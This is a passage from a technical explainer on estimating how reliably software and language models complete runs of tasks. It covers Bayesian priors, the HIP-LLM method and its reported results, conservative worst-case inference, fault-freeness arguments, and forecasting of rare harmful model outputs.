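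Restarting the count also gives a mediocre system repeated chances to pass. A system with θ = 0.9995 has about a 10% chance of completing 4,602 tests without a failure. If the fixes don't change θ and the assessor restarts the count after each failure, the system has about a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts. If it passes, the assessor would put R(1,000) at 82%, when the true figure is 61%.

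Under Littlewood and Wright's rule, every failure stays in the record, even after a fix, and testing continues until the whole record meets the requirement. The table gives the total number of tests needed, including the failed ones. The first column of totals is for a requirement stated as a bound on θ, and the others are for requirements stated as a predictive reliability.

| Failures so far | θ above 0.999, with 99% confidence | R(46) of 99.0% | R(500) of 90.2% | R(1,000) of 82.2% |
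|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,450 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,298 | 14,766 |

All four requirements call for the same number of tests when there are no failures, but a single failure raises that number far more under the predictive ones. With one failure, R(n) is close to the square of N/(N + n), and with two it is close to the cube. Keeping R(n) at the same level therefore takes about twice as many tests after one failure and three times as many after two. For the user with 100 invoices who wants 90% confidence, the total rises from 899 tests with no failures to 1,849 with one and 2,798 with two.

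Under the bound, a late failure can make the next series of tests shorter than the first. If the system fails on the last of its 4,602 tests, it needs only 2,033 more successes. Under the 46-task requirement, it needs another 4,627. Littlewood and Wright proved that a predictive requirement for more than one future task always makes the next series longer than the one before, no matter when the failure occurs. They regard this as a strong reason to state requirements as predictions.

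The totals do not depend on the order of the results, so an assessor can run the tests in batches of similar tasks. The reactor's engineers found it convenient to simulate all the emergencies of one type before moving on to the next, and somebody testing a model on invoices might finish one supplier's invoices before starting another's. An assessor who works this way has to complete the whole test even if a failure occurs early, because a partial test would contain the wrong mix of tasks.

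There are good arguments for restarting. The repaired system is strictly a new one, so the old system's successes may not apply to it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure. For example, a new instruction that stops a model from misreading dates might make it misread amounts. Littlewood and Wright admit that their calculation ignores this danger, since it assumes that θ stays constant.

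One could also argue that their rule is too harsh, because it gives no credit for removing a fault, which ought to improve the system. Littlewood and Wright reply that nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the overall failure rate, and the 1984 IBM study suggests that it may have been almost nothing.

On balance, the case for keeping the failure is stronger, at least when the requirement is a prediction. The rule requires more clean tests after the fix than a restart would (at least 4,627 rather than 4,602 in the 46-task case), so by the time the system passes, the repaired version has met the original requirement on its own results. Even an assessor who distrusts all the earlier successes therefore loses nothing by following the rule, whereas restarting discards the information in the failure.

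Replacing a model with a new version is a bigger change than a fix. Hariri and colleagues allow earlier results to serve as the prior for a new test where this is justified. With a Beta prior, this means adding the old successes to a and the old failures to b. But Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that this can be too optimistic even when the new version is certainly no worse than the old one.

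For example, suppose the old version's record gives a 10% chance that its θ was 0.9 and a 90% chance that it was 0.999, and the new version then passes 100 tests. If we use those probabilities as the new version's prior, the clean test all but rules out 0.9, and R(100) is 90.5%. But the new version might be modestly better, with a θ of 0.99 if the old one's was 0.9. Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 in the prior lowers R(100) to 88.2%, even though this prior assumes a better model. This happens because a model with a θ of 0.99 is much more likely to pass all 100 tests than one with a θ of 0.9, so the clean test doesn't rule it out.

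The old version's record is much less useful if the assessor is not certain that the new version is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who knows the old version's failure probability exactly. If that probability is 0.1% and the assessor is 90% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version's expected failure probability could still be as high as 10%, because the remaining 10% of doubt includes the possibility that it always fails. Only tests of the new version can reduce this expected probability.

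## Combining several kinds of task under uncertain priors

The Beta formula for R(n) handles one kind of task and one prior. Most users give a model several kinds of task, have few test results for some of them, and could not defend one exact prior. In November 2025, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues proposed a method for this situation called HIP-LLM, where HIP stands for "hierarchical imprecise probability". The hierarchy groups related kinds of task, so that results on one kind affect the estimate for another. "Imprecise" means that the method starts from a range of priors and produces a range of answers.

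### Pooling evidence from related tasks

HIP-LLM sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and divides each domain into kinds of task, such as coding in Python and coding in C++. Each kind has its own success probability θ. Within a domain, every θ comes from the same Beta distribution, which has two parameters. The average success probability in the domain is μ (mu), and ν (nu) measures how closely the different kinds cluster around that average. In the notation used so far, a is μν and b is (1−μ)ν. After N tests with r failures, the posterior for one kind of task is

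Beta(N − r + μν, r + (1−μ)ν).

The prior therefore counts as ν extra tests, of which a share μ succeeded. If μ is 0.85 and ν is 50, the prior adds 42.5 successes and 7.5 failures. A kind of task with 10 successes in 10 tests has a posterior mean of 52.5/60, or 0.875, which is close to the domain's average of 0.85. A kind with 990 successes in 1,000 tests has a posterior mean of 1,032.5/1,050, or 0.983, which is close to its own observed success rate of 0.99.

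If μ and ν were fixed, the prior would have too much influence on the estimate. For a model that passed 1,000 tests without a failure, the estimate would still include the prior's 7.5 failures, and R(100) would be only about 50%, compared with 91% under a uniform prior. HIP-LLM instead treats μ and ν as unknown, giving μ a Beta distribution and ν a Gamma distribution (which covers all positive numbers), and updates both with the test results. Good results on one kind of task raise μ, which raises the estimates for the other kinds in the domain. If the 1,000 tests in the example moved μ from 0.85 to 0.95, the estimate for the kind with only ten tests would rise from 0.875 to 0.958.

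This helps only if the grouping is sensible. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat domains as independent on the grounds that, for example, coding and law draw on different skills and training data. An assessor who doubts this can place both in one larger domain. Grouping tasks that differ more than they appear to is riskier. If a model reads typed invoices well and handwritten ones badly, pooling could make a few lucky successes on handwritten invoices look like solid evidence that it reads them reliably. If a domain has only two kinds of task, the results contain little information about ν, so the strength of the pooling depends mostly on the prior.

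### From the task mix to the curve

The next step weights each θ by the operational profile. HIP-LLM does this in two stages, first within each domain and then across domains, but the result is the same as a single weighted average. Raising it to the power n gives the reliability curve:

R(n) = (w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …)^n.

Each w is the weight of the domain multiplied by the weight of that kind of task within it.

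Averaging θ across tasks before raising it to the nth power assumes each task in the run is drawn independently from the mix. Suppose half the tasks have a θ of 0.99 and half have a θ of 0.90. The average is 0.945, so R(10) is 56.8%. If each run instead consisted of ten tasks of a single kind, chosen by a coin toss, the chance of a failure-free run would be the average of 90.4% and 34.9%, or 62.7%. A user whose work arrives in batches of a single kind needs the second calculation.

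Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set out the statistical model in six theorems. Three give the posterior distribution of the success probability θ for one kind of task, for a domain and for the whole AI model. The other three give the posterior distribution of θ to the power n at each of these levels. To get it, we simply raise each percentile of θ to the power n, as we did with the lower bound for model A.

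The weighted average is harder because there is no general formula for the distribution of a sum of Beta variables, so HIP-LLM uses simulation. It draws values of μ and ν from their posterior, then a θ for each kind of task, computes the weighted average and raises it to the power n. The mean of 3,000 such draws is the predictive reliability under one prior.

### Turning a vague belief into an envelope

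The assessor still has to choose four numbers: the parameters of the Beta distribution for μ (again called a and b) and those of the Gamma distribution for ν (c and d). HIP-LLM accepts an interval for each. It repeats the calculation for many combinations of values from these intervals and reports the lowest and highest result at each n, which form the envelope. The range of 0.69 to 0.995 for the GPT-5-mini agent's R(10) was a simple envelope. Unlike a 95% interval, an envelope has no probability attached and shows only how much the answer depends on the choice of prior.

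Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an assessor who expects, with moderate confidence, that a model's success probability on reasoning tasks is between 0.8 and 0.9. They give moderate confidence the same weight as 30 to 100 earlier tests. If m is the expected success probability and s is the weight, then a = ms and b = (1−m)s, so a lies between 24 and 90 and b between 3 and 20. The assessor also expects different kinds of reasoning task to be fairly similar, which they represent by an expected ν of 30 to 100.

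The effect is easiest to see with one kind of task and the Beta(a, b) prior directly on θ. Suppose 95% of the test tasks succeed.

| Test results | Lowest R(10) | Highest R(10) |
|---|---|---|
| 95 successes in 100 tests | 27% | 54% |
| 950 successes in 1,000 tests | 52% | 59% |

The lowest figures come from an expectation of 0.8 with a weight of 100 tests, and the highest from an expectation of 0.9 with a weight of 30. Since the model did better than the assessor expected, a heavier prior lowers the estimate more. After 100 tests of the model, two people who both hold the stated belief could give estimates of the chance of completing ten tasks that differ by a factor of two. After 1,000 tests, the difference is only 7 percentage points.

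Converting m and s to a and b can admit priors that contradict the assessor's beliefs, because the theorems let a and b vary separately within their intervals. For an assessor who expects a success probability of 0.8 to 0.9, the intervals also allow a = 24 with b = 20, which gives an expected probability of 0.55, and a = 90 with b = 3, which gives 0.97. Including such combinations widens the envelope after 100 tests from 27–54% to 16–66%. It also widens the range for the expected value of ν, which could then be anything from about 9 to more than 300. It is better to vary m and s directly and compute a and b from each pair.

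Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also changed the four parameters one at a time. Changing a and b mainly shifted the envelope up or down, while changing c and d mainly made it wider or narrower. Changing d affected the width more than changing c, because raising d directly weakens the pooling.

### What HIP-LLM adds to HiBayES

HiBayES, a statistical framework that Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues published in 2025, pools evidence across related tasks and gives a full posterior distribution for each success probability. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues borrowed its grouping of tasks and choice of benchmarks. They point out that HiBayES has no explicit operational profile, so its overall estimate reflects whatever mix of tasks the test contained. It also estimates the probability of failure only for a single task, and it uses a single non-informative prior, chosen to express as little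 knowledge as possible.

Anyone with posterior samples from HiBayES can weight them by a different mix of tasks and raise the result to the power n in a line or two of code. The envelope is a more substantial addition, and it matters most when there are few tests or almost no failures, because the prior then influences the curve most.

The extra calculation can run on modest hardware. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ran HIP-LLM on an ordinary cloud processor, where it used less than a third of a gigabyte of memory even with 40 kinds of task in each of two domains.

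### The four-model experiment

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. The coding domain consisted of MBPP and DS-1000, a set of data-science problems in Python, and the reasoning domain of the two reading benchmarks, BoolQ and RACE-H. They weighted the domains by dataset size, which gave coding 0.149 and reasoning 0.851. The priors were vague, with a and b between 1 and 12 and c and d between 1 and 25.

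The reported predictive reliability for a single task was between about 0.80 and 0.87, depending on the model, and reliability over n tasks fell steeply as n grew. A θ of 0.80 gives an R(10) of 11% and an R(20) of 1%, and a θ of 0.87 gives 25% and 6%, so none of these models could be trusted with even ten such tasks in a row.

The order of the models was the same at every n. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, GPT-4o was a close second, and Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were behind, with GPT-4o-mini usually last. This stability is to be expected, because the four benchmarks have roughly 8,000 questions in total, which leaves little uncertainty about θ. When θ is known, a model with a higher θ also has a higher θ^n for every n.

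The envelopes were narrow at n = 1, widest at about n = 6, and narrower again for longer runs. They may be slightly too narrow throughout, because the researchers tried 160 combinations of prior parameters per domain, and such a sample can miss the most extreme ones.

### Why the envelope is widest near six tasks

Suppose that two priors lead to estimates of θ that differ by a small amount δ (delta). The resulting values of θ^n differ by approximately the slope of θ^n multiplied by δ:

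width ≈ nθ^(n−1)δ.

The factor n makes the gap grow with the length of the run, because each extra task adds another opportunity for the difference in θ to matter. The factor θ^(n−1) shrinks it, because both curves are falling towards zero. To find the peak, take the logarithm of nθ^(n−1) and set its derivative with respect to n, which is 1/n + ln θ, equal to zero. This gives

n = −1/ln θ.

For θ = 0.85, the width is greatest at n = 6.2, or at 6 among whole numbers, which fits the experiment. At the peak, θ^n equals 1/e, or about 37%, for any θ. The choice of prior therefore matters most, in percentage points, for runs in which the model would fail about once on average.

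For more reliable models, the envelope reaches its greatest width after more tasks, and that width is much larger. At θ = 0.85, the envelope at its widest is 2.7 times as wide as it is for a single task. At θ = 0.99, it is widest at about 100 tasks, where it is 37 times as wide as for a single task, so a disagreement of 0.1 percentage points about θ becomes one of 3.7 points about R(100).

This also helps to explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose prediction Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe as the most uncertain, had the widest envelope of the four models. For the same δ, the envelope's maximum width is three times its starting width at θ = 0.87, but only twice at θ = 0.80. The model with the highest θ would therefore have the widest envelope even if the evidence about all four were equally good.

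Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues interpret the envelope's narrowing after the peak as growing confidence that the models will fail somewhere in a long run. This is right, since both ends of the envelope are close to zero, but the relative uncertainty keeps growing. Dividing the width by θ^n gives nδ/θ, which rises in proportion to n. The table compares two estimates of θ, 0.84 and 0.86.

| n | R(n) at θ = 0.84 | R(n) at θ = 0.86 | Difference | Ratio |
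|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 86% | 2 points | 1.02 |
| 6 | 35.1% | 40.5% | 5.3 points | 1.15 |
| 20 | 3.1% | 4.9% | 1.8 points | 1.60 |
| 50 | 0.016% | 0.053% | 0.04 points | 3.2 |

For somebody deciding whether to risk a single run of 50 tasks, the uncertainty in the last row makes no difference, because the answer is no under either estimate. The ratio between the estimates matters to somebody who can make many attempts. Getting one run of 50 tasks without a failure would take about 6,100 attempts on average if θ is 0.84, and about 1,900 if θ is 0.86.

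### A ranking that does not fit the scores

The model order reported by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conflicts with their table of benchmark scores. The table below keeps that order and shows the scores, the combined weight of each benchmark, each model's weighted average and the R(n) that average implies.

| | Weight | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
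| MBPP | 3.0% | 0.450 | 0.471 | 0.447 | 0.440 |
| DS-1000 | 11.9% | 0.493 | 0.420 | 0.483 | 0.490 |
| BoolQ | 41.1% | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.883 | 0.890 |
| RACE-H | 44.0% | 0.840 | 0.552 | 0.859 | 0.820 |
| Weighted average | | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| R(5) | | 35% | 15% | 35% | 32% |
| R(10) | | 12% | 2% | 12% | 10% |

By these scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 are tied, GPT-4o-mini is just behind them, and GPT-4o is last by a wide margin. GPT-4o's R(1) would be 0.68, well below the reported range of 0.80 to 0.87. The top of that range is also inconsistent with these scores, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have to succeed on about 94% of the reasoning questions to reach 0.87 overall, and its scores average 87%.

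The priors can't account for the gap, because they are worth an average of 25 tests at most. Even if GPT-4o had answered only 100 RACE-H questions and the prior added 25 perfect answers, its estimate on that benchmark would rise only from 0.55 to 0.64. It would need about 0.85 to match the two Claude models.

More likely, some of the graphs used a different set of test results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that Claude Haiku 3.5 is last and GPT-4o second on the curves for RACE-H alone, but Claude Haiku 3.5 has the highest score and GPT-4o the lowest. Their descriptions of the MBPP and DS-1000 curves don't match the scores either. Yet they use GPT-4o's low score of 0.55 when they analyze different task mixes.

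Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues revised the paper for *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* in March 2026 but kept the same scores, weights and ranking, so the conflict remains. Their data and code are public, and rerunning the calculation should show which numbers are right. Until someone does, GPT-4o's second place is not evidence about the model. The problem does not affect the method or the explanation of the envelope's shape, which holds for any θ.

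### Comparison with simpler methods on synthetic data

The true θ of a real model is unknown, so estimates of it can't be checked directly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore also compared HIP-LLM with three alternatives in the simulation where the true θ was 0.586. One alternative was HiBayES. The other two used a separate Beta prior for each kind of task, with no pooling; one had uniform priors and the other had priors centred on the true values. The table gives the results for 1,900 simulated tests and the correct task mix.

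| Method | Median estimate of θ | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate uniform priors | 0.578 | 0.549 to 0.606 |
| Separate priors centred on the truth | 0.580 | 0.554 to 0.604 |
| HiBayES | 0.575 | 0.546 to 0.601 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.574 to 0.582 | 0.545 to 0.610 |

All four methods gave estimates that were slightly too low, and the differences between them are much smaller than the intervals, so these results can't show which is the most accurate. The priors centred on the truth gave the best single estimate, but a real assessor does not know the truth. HiBayES did slightly worse than the separate uniform priors, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that pooling can introduce bias when data are scarce.

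The true value lies outside HIP-LLM's range of medians but well inside the 90% interval. The range of medians covers only the choice of prior and leaves out chance variation in the test results. That variation mattered far more here, since the 90% interval is about eight times as wide. A narrow range of medians therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

For cautious decisions, the lower end of the 90% interval, 0.545 in this case, is a better worst-case estimate than the lower end of the range of medians, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recommend. Under every prior considered, there is at most a 5% chance that θ lies below 0.545. The lowest median is not cautious enough, because under the prior that produces it there is a 50% chance that θ is lower.

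The table in which HIP-LLM appears to win one comparison easily, with 19,000 simulated tests, contains a mistake. When the weights came from dataset sizes, the preprint gives HIP-LLM an error of at most 0.0006, compared with about 0.005 for the other methods. But with the correct task mix, the table puts HIP-LLM's medians between 0.578 and 0.580 and the lower end of its 90% interval at 0.583, and a median cannot lie below its interval. A second set of weights produces the same contradiction.

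HIP-LLM's intervals are centred almost exactly on the other methods' estimates, so its true medians were probably close to those estimates. If so, its apparent advantage is an error too. That would fit the accompanying text, where Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that all the methods give nearly identical medians once there are this many tests.

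## What can be promised for runs longer than the test

After a clean test of N tasks, a uniform prior gives an R(n) of about 50% for n = N, 9% for n = 10N and 1% for n = 100N. Anyone who promises more than this for a long run is relying on something besides the test results, such as an earlier belief about the model or an assumption about how often the rarest failures occur.

### Why testing alone is not enough

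In their 1993 paper on ultra-high dependability, Littlewood and Strigini worked out how strong the earlier belief has to be. Suppose a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and an engineer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for another million. One prior that supports this conclusion gives the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test starts. The test raises that chance only to 50%, so the engineer must have believed the claim almost as strongly before testing.

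In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long a test without such beliefs would take. They considered aircraft software that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once every 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Such requirements are less extreme when applied to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

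Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that are rarely used and quick to test. If the software received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure in testing would fall to 16 days. A user with 100 invoices is in a similar position, since 899 test invoices are practical to run. The exception doesn't cover the company that runs the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands. With a uniform prior, 90% confidence in a billion failure-free queries would require 9 billion clean tests.

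There is no fixed limit to what testing can establish. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then becomes whether the simulation and the scoring can be trusted.

Combining several systems does not reliably get round the limit, because a test may be too short to show whether they fail independently. If three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, so the engineers would keep assuming independence and underestimate the rate of joint failure more than 300-fold. In an experiment they cite, Knight and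 Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Repeated attempts by one language model have the same weakness. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, majority votes left the model's systematic mistakes in place.

### The worst case that fits a few stated beliefs

If prior beliefs matter this much, an assessor should state only those they can defend. Conservative Bayesian inference is designed for this. In the version by Salako and Muhammad, the assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into a few intervals and states how likely the true value is to lie in each, without specifying how the probability is spread within an interval. The method finds the lowest predictive reliability that any prior consistent with these statements could give.

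Suppose an assessor is 50% sure that a model fails on at most 1 task in 10,000, and has no other opinion about its failure rate. The model passes all 1,000 tests and now faces 1,000 more tasks. In the worst case, the first half of the probability is assigned to a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. The table shows the results when the other half is assigned to various higher rates.

| Failure probability for the other half | Chance of passing the test | R(1,000) after passing |
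|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | almost 0 | 90.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 75.0% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 81.9% | 86.4% |

The possibility of a terrible model doesn't lower the prediction, because the clean test rules it out. The prediction falls most when the model could be good enough to pass the test fairly often but bad enough to fail in the next run. Here, the lowest predicted chance of a failure-free run is 75.0%, which occurs when the second half of the probability is on a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000.

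For a clean test, Salako and Muhammad prove that the worst prior always has this form, with all of each interval's probability at a single point. If the intervals have probabilities w₁, w₂, … and the points are x₁, x₂, …, then

R(n) = [w₁(1−x₁)^(N+n) + w₂(1−x₂)^(N+n) + …] / [w₁(1−x₁)^N + w₂(1−x₂)^N + …].

The points depend on a critical failure probability x\*. Intervals below x\* have their point at the upper end, intervals above it have theirs at the lower end, and the interval that contains x\* has its point at x\* itself. The critical value satisfies

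R(n) = (1−x\*)^n × (N+n)/N.

A computer can solve the two equations by starting with a guess for R(n), calculating x\*, and repeating until the values converge. Since x\* changes with N and n, no single prior is the most cautious for every test and every run.

Salako and Muhammad applied the method to the three claims that needed 4,602 clean tests under the uniform prior. They set boundaries at failure probabilities of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and gave each interval the same probability as the uniform prior does. The assessor is therefore 99.99% sure that the failure probability is above 1 in 10,000, but does not know how far above.

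| Claim | Uniform prior, no failures | Worst case, no failures | Worst case, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(46) of 99.0% | 4,602 | 46,861 | 52,320 |
| R(500) of 90.2% | 4,602 | 49,322 | 54,417 |
| R(1,000) of 82.2% | 4,602 | 51,882 | 56,634 |

The worst case requires ten to eleven times as many tests as the uniform prior. Under the uniform prior, most of the 99.99% lies at high failure probabilities, which a few failure-free tests rule out. In the worst case for the first claim, all of the 99.99% lies at a failure probability of about 1 in 4,200, which takes a long test to rule out. So most of the confidence that the uniform prior gives after 4,602 tests comes from the prior's shape, which few assessors would defend.

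The requirement also depends on where the assessor sets the boundaries. Moving the upper boundary from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 cuts the first requirement to about 39,000 tests, but moving it further, to 1 in 100,000, raises the requirement to 40,440. An assessor should choose boundaries that match the evidence before seeing which give the shortest test. All these figures assume independent tasks, and Salako and Muhammad warn that small departures from independence can have a large effect.

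### When no number of successes is enough

Suppose the assessor has stated only two intervals, as in the example above, and the model then fails one test. The worst-case reliability falls to zero and stays there even if the model passes the next million tests.

This happens because the lower interval includes a failure probability of exactly zero. The worst prior puts all of that interval's probability at zero, and the observed failure rules out zero, since a perfect model cannot fail. The remaining probability is all in the upper interval, which extends to a failure probability of one, and the worst prior puts it arbitrarily close to one. A model that fails that often would almost never produce a million successes, but this prior, which the assessor's statements allow, leaves no other explanation.

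Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative. In their view, the worst case is zero because the assessor's stated beliefs are too weak to exclude it. The remedy is for the assessor to give some probability to a third, middle interval of failure rates, say between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. One failure cannot rule out that whole interval, and further successes will gradually favour it.

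Even then, the top of the middle interval limits what the assessor can claim after a failure. If it is 1 in 5,000, the worst-case R(1,000) after a failure cannot exceed 0.9998^1,000, or 81.9%, however long the test runs. A single failure would therefore rule out the third claim in the table, 82.2%.

### A curve that levels off

Every curve so far falls towards zero as the run gets longer, but the curve stays above zero if the system has some chance of having no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from a prior probability P that the system cannot fail on any task in its intended use. Its reliability over any number of tasks is then at least P. For a system that will face 10,000 tasks, a 90% probability of having no faults gives at least 90% confidence in a failure-free life. Without that belief, the assessor would need to show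 a failure rate of no more than about 1 task in 100,000 to reach the same confidence.

A clean test can raise this floor. Suppose that the system either has no faults or fails with probability x. After N successes,

R(n) = [P + (1−P)(1−x)^(N+n)] / [P + (1−P)(1−x)^N].

As n grows, the second term in the numerator approaches zero, so the probability of a failure-free run falls toward the posterior probability that the system has no faults. If P is 50% and x is 1 in 1,000, this floor is 73% after 1,000 tests without a failure and 99% after 5,000.

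But assessors rarely know x. If it is one in a billion, 5,000 clean tests rule out almost nothing and the floor stays at about 50%. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore find the value of x that gives the lowest reliability for a given test and run. When the run is as long as the test, this lowest reliability is 2√P/(1+√P). The table also gives it for other lengths.

| Length of run | Uniform prior | Worst case, P = 50% | Worst case, P = 90% |
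|---|---|---|---|
| N/10 | 91% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| N | 50% | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 10N | 9% | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| 100N | 1% | 51.6% | 90.5% |

For very long runs, the worst-case confidence in a failure-free run falls back to the prior P, the same as without the test. The test is most useful for runs of up to about its own length.

Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using a uniform distribution for x, because it makes a short clean test seem to prove that there are no faults. The distribution looks pessimistic, since it implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average, but a system that fails so often is very easy to detect. With P at 50% and 1,000 clean tests, R(1,000) is 99.95% under the uniform distribution, compared with 82.8% in the worst case.

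A single genuine failure removes the floor, because it shows that the system has at least one fault. If the assessor has stated no other beliefs, the worst-case reliability falls to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic, because when a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers normally withdraw it and correct the fault, and the corrected product needs a new prior.

### Could an AI system justify such a prior?

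As evidence for a high P, Strigini and Povyakalo suggest a record of similar products from the same developer that turned out to have no faults, or a verification method known to catch nearly all faults. Both are hard to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that an assessor with no earlier opinion would need eight successes in eight similar projects to be 90% confident about the ninth. Even then, some of the eight earlier products may have faults that haven't yet caused a failure.

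Neither kind of evidence exists for a general-purpose language model. The models Kim and colleagues tested made repeatable mistakes even in grade-school arithmetic. Newer models should do better on such problems, but a fault-free one would have to succeed on every task its users might bring. Random sampling makes this harder. Jones and colleagues found that many queries that nearly always get a safe answer have a small chance of getting a harmful one. P should be zero or very close to it for a language model on its own.

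A promise about runs longer than the test is easier to justify for a narrow pipeline. Suppose a model reads invoices and proposes payments, and a short conventional program releases a payment only if the supplier, account and amount match an approved order. If a failure means a wrong payment, the model's mistakes cause no failures as long as the program stops them all. The promise then depends on whether the program has faults. Engineers can check a program this small by inspecting it, testing it exhaustively on small cases or proving properties of it.

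The floor would apply only to that definition of failure. A payment the program blocks may still be a failure for a user who needs all 100 invoices paid overnight. The checks must also cover everything that makes a payment correct. If the approved order is wrong, a perfect program will release a wrong payment. Littlewood and Strigini raise the same objection to mathematical proofs of software, because the proofs apply to a formal description that may not match the real world.

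So a high P is most plausible when a program can fully determine whether a result is correct. For example, a program can check that a sorted list is in order and that no items have been lost or added. Legal advice is at the other extreme, because no program can fully determine whether it is correct. Even for conventional software, turning evidence of good engineering into a value of P takes judgement. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed experiments to test whether the approach works.

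It is easier to defend a claim of "quasi-fault-freeness", Strigini and Povyakalo's term for a failure probability that is tiny but need not be zero, than a claim that the probability is zero. If an assessor is 90% sure that a pipeline fails on at most 1 task in 10 million, then before any testing R(100,000), the probability of completing 100,000 tasks without a failure, is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%. Over 10 million tasks, this lower limit falls to 33%. The limit stays nearly level for a long stretch before it drops, and that stretch may be long enough for a user with a limited number of tasks.

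### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close a successful task came to failing. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used that closeness to forecast rare harmful behaviour in much larger sets of queries than they had tested.

They began by estimating, for each test query, the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour. One way to do this is to ask for many answers to the same query and count how many show it. Two queries that both got a safe answer at the first attempt may have very different values of p, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest p.

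The researchers then extrapolated from these high values. They converted each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and took the ten highest scores in the test. For each of the ten, they plotted the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high against the score, and they fitted a straight line to the points. With 1,000 test queries, the ten points cover roughly the top 1% to the top 0.1%. Extending the line gives the score that only 1 query in 100,000 should reach. They could then use the extended line to estimate the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour, which is 1 − R(n) if the behaviour counts as the failure.

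The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed one of them, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training.

In the main experiment, another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers forecast from samples of 100 to 1,000 of these queries to sets of as many as 90,000, using versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence. Their forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

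Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer went further, from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000. They were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with more than 300 for the simpler method. These forecasts are useful for deciding which behaviours to investigate, but too imprecise to support a promise about a failure-free run. If the forecast chance of a failure is 1%, an error of that size means the true chance could be anywhere from 0.05% to 20%, so R(n) could be anywhere from 80% to 99.95%. The method also gives no error bars, and Jones and colleagues list adding them as future work.

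A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key piece of the dangerous information, which is closer to what a developer cares about. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 50%. This version took more work, since the researchers had to collect 100 to 500 answers to each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure p with fewer samples. The method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference, so 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. In 500 ordinary samples, a behaviour that rare would not appear at all about 95% of the time.

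Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as later queries. An attacker who learns from failed attempts would break this assumption, as would customers who find new uses for the model. Simulating real use can reduce the mismatch between test and later queries, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulation of deployment loses precision when a behaviour becomes rare enough.

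The forecasts also depend on the line staying straight beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues checked this for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and expect it to hold for much larger ones. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here, because a model of failures that is accurate where failures are common enough to count may be wrong where they are rarer. For a billion queries, the straight line is itself a prior belief, and an assessor who relies on it should say so with the forecast.

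## Checking whether tasks fail independently

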